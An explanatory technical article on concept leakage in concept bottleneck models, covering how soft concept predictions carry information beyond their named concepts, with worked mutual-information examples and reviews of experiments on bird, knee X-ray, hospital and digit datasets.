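# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models: how soft concept predictions carry more than the concepts they name

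## What a concept bottleneck model is and what passes through it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of properties people have names for, called concepts, and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier estimates about a hundred attributes from a photograph, such as whether the wings are black or the beak is hooked, and picks a species from those estimates. A birder can read the estimates to see why the classifier chose a crow, and can correct a wrong one to get a new prediction.

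The estimates are usually numbers such as 0.85, and a number can carry information beyond the attribute it stands for. Suppose two species both have black wings, but the model tends to give one of them 0.95 for "black wings" and the other 0.85. The second step can then separate the species by a difference that has nothing to do with wing colour. This extra information in a concept's value is called leakage. A birder who reads "black wings: 0.85" therefore gets an incomplete account of the prediction, and if she changes the value to 1, she may erase the hidden signal and make the species prediction worse. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) argued in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that continuous concept values unavoidably carry extra information, because a concept probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent".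 Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) wrote in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a human supervisor can never be sure whether a high score means the concept is probably present or encodes something else.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard form of these models. Systems for recognising faces and identifying animals had predicted named attributes before the final label as early as 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues turned such a network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for getting the concepts wrong. The CBMs were only slightly less accurate on bird photographs, where the best one misclassified 19.9% of the test set, against 17.5% for the same kind of network without concepts. On knee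 X-rays, they did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better.

### The concept predictor and the label predictor

Write x for the input, c for the true concept values and y for the label. The concept predictor g turns x into k numbers, one for each concept. The label predictor f turns those numbers into a label, so the prediction of the whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The input affects ŷ only through g(x), which is the bottleneck. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a large pretrained image network as g and a single linear layer as f, so a reader can look up each attribute's weight for each species. For X-rays, f was a small three-layer network.

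More recent models often pass the label predictor a vector for each concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) covers them with a more general definition, in which g produces m numbers per concept and a separate scoring function s converts them into the concept probabilities that a person sees. With m = 1 and no conversion, this is the ordinary CBM. With a larger m, the label predictor receives the vectors, while the person sees only the probabilities.

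### Logits, probabilities and binary values

A concept prediction can be a raw score, a confidence between 0 and 1, or a binary value (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*). Given a clear photograph of a crow, the last layer of g might produce a raw score, or logit, of 2.2 for the concept "black wings". The logit is unbounded, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability, here 0.90. A threshold at 0.5 then turns the probability into the binary value 1.

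For a second crow, whose wings are in shadow, the logit is 0.4, the probability is 0.60 and the binary value is again 1. A label predictor can treat the two photographs differently based on this concept only if it receives logits or probabilities, because the binary values are the same. Researchers call logits and probabilities soft concepts and binary values hard concepts.

Concepts can be made hard by sampling as well as by a threshold. Havasi and colleagues draw a 0 or a 1 for each concept according to the predicted probabilities, do this 200 times for each input, and average the resulting label predictions. For the crow in shadow, about 120 of the 200 draws would set black wings to 1.

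Logits and probabilities hold the same information in principle, since the sigmoid is reversible, but they space the values differently. Logits of 5 and 8 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, so a wide gap in the input to a linear label predictor almost disappears. When Koh and colleagues connected f to probabilities instead of logits in a jointly trained bird model, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that this squeezing makes training harder. However, human-style corrections worked better on the probability version.

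### Three ways to train the two parts

Training needs examples with both concept annotations and a label. Let L_C be the concept loss, summed over an example's k concepts, and L_Y the label loss. Each Σ below runs over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes.

In independent training, the two parts never meet until test time:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

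The label predictor learns from the true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch a weakness of the regime.

Sequential training removes the mismatch. The concept predictor learns exactly as before and then stays fixed, and the label predictor learns from its outputs:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

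f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

The concept loss weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors in joint training. As λ approaches 0, the concept loss stops affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. The concept loss for birds is a sum over 112 attributes, so even at λ = 0.01 the average attribute error has about the same weight as the label error (112 × 0.01 = 1.12).

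Only joint training uses the label loss to train g, which is the most direct way for label information to enter the concept values. But Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage after sequential training.

### Interventions

An intervention, as Koh and colleagues defined it, replaces a predicted concept value with the true one at test time and reruns the label predictor. If a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is an artefact of the image, she corrects that value and reads off the new grade. She is editing a number inside the model, so the concept need not cause the label in reality. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, but its true value can still improve the prediction.

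For X-rays, the annotated value can directly replace the prediction, because the model predicts each concept on the same scale as the annotation. This doesn't work for the bird models that pass on logits, because a certain "yes" corresponds to a logit of infinity. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the attribute is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. For example, if those percentiles were 4 and −6 for "black wings", a black-winged bird with a mistaken logit of −1.4 would have it changed to 4. They also corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept.

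The ability to change a prediction by editing a concept was a main selling point of CBMs. If a network predicts concepts as a second output alongside the label, editing a concept does not change the label. With a probe, a small classifier that reads concepts out of a trained network, it is unclear how to change one concept without changing the others. With a CBM the edit is simple, and it also yields explanations of the form "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grade scale from 0 to 3.

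Every correction in these tests came from stored annotations, used as an oracle, rather than from a radiologist or birder. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. They also reported that corrections slightly raised the error of one jointly trained X-ray model (λ = 0.01).

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second use for interventions, in which an expert gives the model a hint, such as the presence of bone spurs, before it has made any mistake. He uses "intervenability" to mean that label accuracy rises as people supply more true concept values, and he treats it as a test of whether the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

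### Mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Toss a fair coin and cover it. Anyone who has to guess the result A faces one bit of uncertainty, written H(A) = 1. If B is a truthful report of the toss, knowing B removes all of it, so I(A;B) = 1. If B is the toss of some other coin, knowing it removes nothing and I(A;B) = 0. A reporter who is right nine times out of ten falls in between: the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the report is worth about 0.53. In general

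I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known.

The conditional version, I(A;B|C), measures how much information B adds about A when C is already known. If A is a coin flip and C reports it truthfully, a second report B adds nothing, so I(A;B|C) = 0. Conditioning can also increase the value. Let A and B be separate flips of fair coins, and let C record whether they match. B alone gives no information about A, but B and C together determine it, so I(A;B) = 0 while I(A;B|C) = 1.

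Two coins can also illustrate leakage. A reporter sees both coins and gives the probability that the first shows heads. If the first coin is heads, the reporter answers 0.9 when the second is heads and 0.8 when it is tails. If the first coin is tails, the answers are 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The exact answer gives a full bit about each coin, but rounding it to 0 or 1 removes the information about the second coin and still identifies the first correctly every time.

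For CBMs, Havasi and colleagues use the condition I(y;x|c) = 0, which means that once the true concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the label. When the condition fails, the concept set is incomplete, and a model restricted to hard concepts will do worse than an ordinary network.

Picking one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, while 112 binary concepts could hold up to 112 bits, so even hard concepts have far more capacity than the task needs. The constraint is therefore on what the values are supposed to mean, and training enforces that meaning only through the concept loss.

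### The three datasets

Much of the evidence on leakage comes from a few datasets, and how their concepts came about affects what the results can support.

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled with 312 binary attributes. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and two workers might mark the same belly as red and as rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. These concepts are class-level, meaning that every bird of a species has the same labels, regardless of its sex or age or whether the wing is visible in the picture. According to *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck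 Models* (2024), the 112 attributes are enough to distinguish all the species. Each species therefore has its own true concept vector, and a concept predictor can do well on an attribute that isn't visible in the picture by recognising the species. To study incomplete concept sets on CUB, researchers have to remove attributes. The experiments in the *Tree-Based* paper keep 45 of them, and Espinosa Zarlenga's keep 22.

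The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) data consist of 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of how severe the arthritis is, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels. Their ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. The concepts are ordinal, so each records a degree and not just presence. Radiologists rated them for each knee individually, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. For patients who never reached the usual threshold for arthritis, most of the concepts were not rated and are assumed to be zero.

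The third dataset comes from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. Havasi and colleagues used it to predict an early warning score (EWS), a number from 0 to 15 used to alert staff to abnormal vital signs. The dataset covers 17,289 patients and 796,250 time steps, with 13 input features. The records contain no concept annotations, so they computed 22 synthetic concepts from five vital signs, such as "mild fever" and "severe hypotension". The score is the sum of the points for each concept, with one point for mild fever and three for severe hypotension. The concept set is therefore complete by construction, which is unlikely on a real ward.

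## Leakage, impurity and incompleteness as three separate faults

Researchers use "leakage" for three faults that have different causes and need different repairs. The list of concepts can omit something that matters for the label (incompleteness). The value for one concept can reveal other concepts (impurity). The values that reach the label predictor can hold information beyond the concepts they name (leakage in the narrow sense). These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

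Capital letters below stand for quantities that vary between examples. Ĉ stands for the values that the concept predictor passes on, C₁ for the true value of the first concept, and Ĉ₁ for the model's value for that concept.

### What each fault is a property of

A concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) > 0. Incompleteness depends on the data and the chosen concepts, not on the model.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the biopsy image contains some trace of this spread, the concept set is incomplete, and a better network or longer training won't make it complete.

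Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, use a broader condition, H(Y|C) > 0, which means that some uncertainty about the label remains once the concepts are known. They assume that the input determines the label, which makes this condition equivalent to I(Y;X|C) > 0. The two differ when labels are noisy. If a careless annotator flips 10% of a set of binary labels at random, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain however good the concepts are. The input cannot remove that uncertainty either, so I(Y;X|C) = 0 and the model has no further information about the label to leak.

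Impurity is a property of one concept's representation in a trained model. The representation of concept i is impure if it predicts some other concept j better than the true value of concept i would:

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

The right-hand side is needed because real concepts are correlated. Many birds with black wings also have black tails, so even a perfect value for "black wings" gives some information about the tail.

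Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, set a stricter standard, I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ) = 0, under which a value holds no information about the input beyond its own concept. They point out that the concept loss rewards a value for encoding all of its concept but never penalises it for encoding anything else. A single value could therefore encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. Their standard also rules out variation that may be harmless. The earlier values of 0.90 for a crow in good light and 0.60 for a crow in shadow would fail it, even if the lighting is unrelated to any other concept or to the label.

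Leakage concerns the information that reaches the label predictor. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines it over all the concepts together as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information the predicted concept values give about the label when the true concepts are already known. Parisini and colleagues, like Espinosa Zarlenga, instead take one concept at a time. Concept-task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), meaning that the predicted value gives more information about the label than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage occurs when the predicted value gives more information about other concepts than the true concept does, which makes the value impure.

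A value can leak without being impure. In the opening example of two black-winged species, if the two species share every annotated concept, the value reveals the species but no other concept.

The literature doesn't always distinguish these faults. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines "task leakage" as I(Y;X|C) > 0, which is the condition for incompleteness. Under that definition, leakage can be present in a dataset before any model is trained on it, and even if the label predictor receives only the true concepts.

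### The best possible prediction from two concepts out of three

Mahinpei and colleagues built a small dataset in which the effect of a missing concept can be calculated exactly. They drew three coordinates independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Each coordinate has a binary concept that is 1 if the coordinate is positive, so the concepts are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is 1 if at least two concepts are 1. The model receives seven features computed from the coordinates, including w + sin w for each coordinate w. Since w + sin w always has the same sign as w, the input determines all three concepts and therefore the label.

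Now suppose that only the first two concepts have names. Half the time they agree, and the majority is settled whatever the third one is. The other half of the time they disagree and the third concept decides, which makes the label a coin toss for anyone who knows only the first two. The best possible accuracy is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

The label is 1 in half of the cases, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Knowing the two named concepts leaves ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits of uncertainty. The concepts therefore supply 0.5 of the 1 bit, and the input supplies the other 0.5, so I(Y;X|C) = 0.5 bits.

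The paper also reports the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random example with label 1 gets a higher score than a random example with label 0, counting ties as half. The best score available here is the number of named concepts that are 1. Half the examples with label 1 score 2 and half score 1, while half the examples with label 0 score 1 and half score 0. Both examples score 1 in a quarter of pairs, and every other pair is ordered correctly, so the highest possible AUC is ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.875.

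When Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network on the true values of the two named concepts, it reached an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.875, exactly as derived. This is the maximum possible accuracy, because the third concept decides half of the cases and a guess at it is right half the time. Mahinpei and colleagues mistakenly put the maximum at about 83%, or ⅔ + ⅓ × ½. They reasoned that two of the three concepts provide two thirds of the information, and so counted the third concept as deciding a third of the cases instead of half.

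Havasi and colleagues turned incompleteness into a score:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X).

The numerator is the information the true concepts carry about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the input carry together. The denominator exceeds the numerator by I(Y;X|C), which is never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the set is complete, and 0 means the concepts are independent of the label. The two named concepts above score 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Random label flips don't lower a complete set's score below 1, since they reduce the numerator and the denominator equally.

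Nobody knows these quantities exactly for real data, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with a model that has a side channel, extra units through which the label predictor receives further information from the input. The denominator comes from how well the model predicts the label when the side channel is computed from the input. The numerator comes from how well it predicts the label when a small second network fills in the side channel from the concepts alone. If the side channel is too small or badly trained to carry the information the concepts lack, the denominator comes out too low and the concept set looks more complete than it is.

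As a simpler check, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concepts, starting with a linear one, before training any CBM. If even the most flexible classifier predicts the label poorly, they consider the concept set incomplete. Noisy labels would produce the same result, so it helps to compare the classifier's accuracy with that of an ordinary network trained on the input.

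### Models trained with and without the third concept

Mahinpei and colleagues then trained three CBMs jointly on 2,000 examples from the same data and tested them on 1,000 others. M1 had three units, one for each concept. M2 had two units, one for each of two named concepts, and no annotation for the third concept. M3 was the same as M2 but had a spare unit that could represent anything useful for predicting the label.

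M2's label predictor received only two numbers, yet M2 reached an AUC of 0.999 for the label. No method that uses only the true values of the two concepts can exceed 0.875, so the two numbers must also have carried information about the third concept, which the label predictor used.

The result depended on the concept loss weight λ, which took five values from 0.001 to 10. M2's label AUC stayed above 0.98 and its accuracy above 90% for every λ up to 0.1. At large λ, its accuracy fell well below that of an ordinary network, as one would expect if the concept loss was removing information about the third concept from the two units.

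To locate the information, the researchers measured how well each unit alone predicts each concept. Because the concepts are independent, a pure unit should have an AUC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the others. The table gives the results at λ = 0.1, which generally offered the best balance between concept and label predictions.

| Model | Own concept | Other named concepts | Unnamed third concept |
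|---|---|---|---|
| M1, three named units | 0.9995–0.9999 | 0.63–0.67 | none |
| M2, two named units | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| M3, the two named units | 0.9997–1.0000 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

An AUC of 0.75 is about as high as it can get here. The AUC compares examples in which the third concept is 1 with examples in which it is 0. In half of these pairs, the two examples differ in the unit's own concept. A unit that ranks its own concept perfectly must order these pairs by that concept, which gives the right order for the third concept half the time. In the other half, the two examples share the unit's own concept, so the unit can order every pair correctly by the third concept. The maximum is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. M2's units didn't rank their own concepts quite perfectly, so this limit is only approximate for them, but they seem to have carried nearly as much information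 about the third concept as they could. They also predicted their own concepts slightly worse than M1's units did.

M1's units were impure even though it had every concept it needed. A similar calculation shows that a unit that held only its own concept and the label would score 0.625 for each of the other concepts, because the label depends on them. M1's scores of 0.63 to 0.67 are close to that, so much of its impurity could be label information that happens to predict the other concepts. A test of how well a unit predicts other concepts cannot distinguish label information from direct information about those concepts.

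The spare unit in M3 was meant to capture the missing concept so that the named units would not encode it. Its AUC for the third concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 over repeated runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that it does not consistently align with that concept. The average is hard to interpret because a unit that separates the two cases perfectly but in reverse has an AUC of 0, and nothing in the training loss fixes the direction of a spare unit. A unit with no information would score about 0.5 in every run, so a spread as wide as 0.4 suggests that in some runs the unit did carry the third concept, in one direction or the other. The named units still predicted the third concept with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.69, so the spare unit reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

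Parisini and colleagues tested the effect of incompleteness more widely in 2025. They removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets: a variant of the majority data, two sets of synthetic images of simple shapes, the CUB birds, and HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts. A classifier given the true values of all the concepts predicted the label almost perfectly on every dataset, but its accuracy fell to between 65.5% and 84% with the reduced sets. They then trained soft CBMs at three levels of λ on each dataset and found more leakage with the reduced set in 14 of 15 comparisons.

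### Why a complete concept set can still leak

Several papers treat incompleteness as the condition for leakage. Almudévar and colleagues write that leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the label, and Makonnen and colleagues tie it to the same failure. For all the concept values taken together, this is correct, and the proof is short. Suppose the set is complete, so that I(Y;X|C) = 0. The concept predictor computes Ĉ from X alone, and processing X cannot add information about Y, so

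I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C) = 0,

I(Y;Ĉ) ≤ I(Y;Ĉ,C) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;Ĉ|C) = I(Y;C).

The predicted concept vector therefore cannot contain more information about the label than the true concepts do. If the concept set is incomplete, the same steps show that the excess is at most I(Y;X|C), which is 0.5 bits in the majority example.

The proof sets no such limit for a single value. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and both concepts are fair coins. The two concepts determine the label, so the set is complete, while either concept alone gives no information about it. Now let the concept predictor produce these values:

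| True concepts | Label | Ĉ₁ | Ĉ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A threshold at 0.5 recovers both concepts correctly in every row. But Ĉ₁ takes a different value in each row, so it alone determines the second concept and the label. It carries one bit about the label, while the true first concept carries none, so the whole bit is leakage under the concept-by-concept definition. But the joint measure I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero, because the true concepts already determine the label.

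This arrangement may also help the label predictor. No linear classifier can compute "exactly one" from the true values, and the best one gets three of the four rows right. With the values in the table, a sum is enough, because Ĉ₁ + Ĉ₂ is 1.4 in the two rows with label 1 and 0 or 1.2 in the others. Parisini and colleagues tested this cause of leakage on three of their datasets, using complete concept sets and linear label predictors. When they made the label depend on the concepts in a non-linear way, a linear classifier trained on the true concepts reached only 69% to 86%. The CBMs leaked more than their counterparts with linear labels in 7 of 9 comparisons, and a high λ was generally not enough to compensate. A more flexible label predictor could solve this problem, but adding concepts wouldn't.

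Leakage can appear even when the label is simple. In another experiment, Parisini and colleagues used two concepts and a label that is 1 when either is present. At λ = 1, a soft CBM's values for the first concept varied with the second concept and with the label, although thresholding them at 0.5 gave essentially the same concept accuracy as a hard CBM. At λ = 0.01, those values were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Parisini and colleagues suggest that information about other concepts can serve as error correction, because it gives the label predictor a second source when one concept prediction is poor.

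Soft values can also improve label prediction when the concept set is complete, without carrying anything about other concepts. The proof compares predictions with the true concepts, but at test time a label predictor has only the predicted concepts, and applying a threshold to them discards information. For example, suppose a single concept is identical to the label, and its predictor outputs 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 equally often, each a correct probability. After a threshold, the prediction is right 75% of the time and gives 0.19 bits of information about the label, whereas the true concept would give 1 bit. The probabilities give 0.28 bits because they distinguish confident predictions from doubtful ones.

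A soft model can therefore outperform its own thresholded version without leakage. Havasi and colleagues describe a related advantage of soft predictions for concepts that exclude each other, such as fur and scales. A concept predictor that treats them separately can give both some probability, and a label predictor that uses these probabilities can learn what such combinations mean. A model that outperforms one given the true concepts, as M2 did, is stronger evidence of leakage.

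### Information that is present and information that is used

A concept value may contain information that the label predictor ignores. If a linear label predictor gives a unit a weight of zero, that unit doesn't affect the prediction, however impure it is. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on true concepts, so it cannot have learned what the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 means. Fractional values still change its output, but not according to any code it has learned.

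Definitions differ on whether such information counts as leakage. Havasi and colleagues describe leakage as something the label predictor learns to exploit, and say it occurs in soft CBMs after sequential or joint training. The mutual-information definitions refer only to what the concept values contain. M2 meets both descriptions, because it could not have reached its label accuracy without the third concept. The evidence of use is weaker for M1, since the three true concepts would have been enough to predict the label. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the first concept appeared more important in the learned label predictors than in the true majority rule, where all three concepts count equally.

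The distinction also matters for interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no property of the concept representation can by itself guarantee that corrections will help, because the outcome also depends on how the label predictor uses the representation. If a model keeps its concept values and its extra information in separate units, but its label predictor relies almost entirely on the extra units, editing the concepts has little effect.

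A model can also bypass its concepts while showing almost no leakage in them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concept-task and interconcept leakage for several kinds of concept-based model, with one training run each. An ordinary CBM scored 0.0523 for concept-task leakage. An energy-based CBM, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together, got 0.0017 for concept-task leakage and 0.0000 for interconcept leakage. Its concept-task score was so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

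## How a concept probability comes to carry other information

Extra information gets into a concept value in two ways. A concept probability depends on where the input lies relative to the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it carries some information about that position even if nobody trained it to. When the concept predictor and label predictor are trained together, the label loss can also reward the concept predictor for encoding the label in small differences between concept values.

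### Distance from the decision surface

The decision surface of a concept is the set of inputs to which the concept predictor gives a probability of exactly 0.5. For a linear concept predictor with weights w and offset b, the logit is

z = w·x + b,

and the surface is where z = 0. The signed distance from x to this surface is z/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The logit is therefore the distance times a constant, and the probability σ(z) rises with the distance. A threshold keeps only the side of the surface on which the input lies. A deep network computes its logits in the same way from its last hidden layer, so the relevant distance is between activations in that layer rather than between pixels.

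Mahinpei and colleagues held that soft concepts necessarily encode how the data are spread along the directions perpendicular to the decision surfaces. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a concept score as meant to approximate P(C = 1 | X = x). Better training would not remove the effect, because even the exact value of that probability varies with the input.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric account of the same effect. The concept outputs project the data onto the lower-dimensional subspace spanned by the concept predictor's weights, and the projection preserves some of the data's structure. The paper's simplest dataset has four clusters in a plane, with one concept and one label. The last two columns below show what a concept predictor with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 would output at each cluster's centre.

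| Cluster centre | Concept | Label | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The true concept gives no information about the label, because each concept value covers one cluster of each label. But the concept predictor gives each of the four clusters a different probability, so a label predictor can learn that values near 0.12 and 0.73 go with label 0 and the other two with label 1. Lockhart and colleagues used a small neural network as the concept predictor and a nearest-neighbour classifier as the label predictor, which assigns the majority label of the three closest training examples. Over 20 runs, the average accuracy was 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard ones. A linear label predictor could use less of this information, since the labels alternate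 along the probability scale and a single threshold gets at most three of the four clusters right.

One concept preserves one direction in the data. Each additional concept can preserve another, even if the concept is meaningless. If a linear predictor has as many independent concepts as the input has dimensions, its logits completely determine the input.

### Predicting parity from concepts that never occur

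Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true concept values were therefore (0, 0) for every image, so a label predictor that received them could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

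The concept predictor and the label predictor were both networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. They were trained sequentially, so the label loss never affected the concept predictor. The label predictor still reached 69% test accuracy from the two concept probabilities.

To find out what the probabilities contained, the researchers compared the concept activations with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5", so each activation shared about half its variance with that component (0.72² ≈ 0.52 and 0.67² ≈ 0.45). A classifier that received only this component predicted parity correctly 86% of the time, so the concept activations had kept some of the component's information about parity.

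A concept predictor trained only on zeros can still pass on information. Lockhart and colleagues built a simpler version of this situation, with clusters in which the concept is always absent. The concept predictor learns a surface that lies beyond all the data. Every point then gets a low probability, but points farther from the surface get lower ones, so the probabilities still separate the clusters. Soft concepts gave an accuracy of 98.1% on this dataset, and hard concepts gave 47.4%.

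They also repeated the digit experiment ten times, although they describe the missing digits as threes and fours. The average accuracy was 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones. When they put the missing digits back, it was 64.2% with soft concepts and 59.6% with hard ones. The result for hard concepts is close to the expected 60%, since the two concepts determine the parity of about a fifth of the images and the rest must be guessed (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The advantage of soft concepts thus fell from about 17 percentage points to less than 5 once the concepts occurred in the data, so the original experiment shows that leakage is possible but overstates its usual size.

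*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) explains the parity result differently. It describes the model as trained on fours and fives and tested on other digits, and interprets leakage as a form of domain shift, in which the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Its remedy is to detect and reject unfamiliar inputs. Domain shift may well make leakage worse, but leakage can occur without it. Mahinpei and colleagues used no fours or fives at any stage, and the four clusters above leak without any unfamiliar inputs.

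### Two features and three concepts

In the digit experiment, the concepts were irrelevant to the label. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a dataset, small enough to plot, whose concepts are relevant to the label but not sufficient to predict it. Each example has two features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 examples per concept. About 60% of the examples have a positive label, and the boundary between positive and negative cuts across the concepts. They trained label predictors on four kinds of input.

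| Input to the label predictor | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, linear outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

With the true concepts, the best available rule is to call two of the concepts positive and the third negative, which gives 74.5% accuracy. The concept predictor with linear outputs identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet label predictions based on its outputs were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than that rule.

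A plot of the outputs shows why. Exactly one concept is present in each example, so the three outputs depend on one another and all the points lie on a plane. The concept predictor had in effect mapped the two-dimensional features onto this plane with only slight distortion, so the label boundary was still easy to learn. Most of the accuracy came from the features passing through nearly unchanged, so the small drop from 99.3% to 95.9% does not show that the three concepts explain the label almost completely.

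Accuracy dropped to 89.5% with sigmoid outputs, even though the data, the concepts and the label were the same. The sigmoid's squeezing distorts the data much more strongly, which makes the label boundary harder for the next network to learn. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that label accuracy in such a model depends on the activation function, the architecture and the learning rate, as well as on the data. Label accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the concepts explain the label.

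How much leakage remains after training also depends on whether the model outputs concepts as logits or probabilities. Parisini and colleagues found that the two kinds of model leaked about equally when concept supervision was weak, but that logit models leaked more when it was strong.

### When training rewards a code

So far, the concept predictor has had no incentive to reveal the label. Joint training creates one, because the label loss also adjusts the concept predictor. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that must distinguish cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts are (1, 1) in every case and cannot separate them. But the concept predictor can give "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats, and do the reverse for dogs. Some illustrative numbers make the incentive clear:

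| Animal | Fur | Tail | Fur − tail | After a threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | (1, 1) |
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | (1, 1) |

The thresholded concepts are correct for every animal, so concept accuracy is 100% and shows nothing unusual, but the sign of the difference always identifies the animal.

The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln p, where p is its predicted probability. Suppose that without the code the concept predictor would give 0.85 to both concepts. The concept loss per animal would then be

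−2 ln 0.85 ≈ 0.3250.

With the code it is

−ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 ≈ 0.3285.

The increase is only 0.0035, because raising one value and lowering the other almost cancel out (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while 0.85² = 0.7225).

The code changes the label loss far more than the concept loss. If cats and dogs are equally common, a label predictor without the code can do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With the code, it can compute the probability of a cat as σ(50 × (fur − tail)). For a cat this is σ(5) ≈ 0.993, and the loss falls to about 0.007. This drop of 0.686 is roughly 200 times the rise in the concept loss, so the code reduces the joint loss at any concept loss weight λ below about 200.

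That ratio depends on the starting point. If the concept predictor would otherwise have given 0.9 to both concepts, lowering one of them to 0.8 raises the concept loss by ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.118, and the code lowers the total loss only for λ below about 6. A narrower gap can also work. Values of 0.90 and 0.89 add just 0.011 to the concept loss, and a label predictor with weights ten times as large separates the animals equally well. Strong concept supervision therefore makes the code smaller and more fragile before it stops the code from lowering the total loss.

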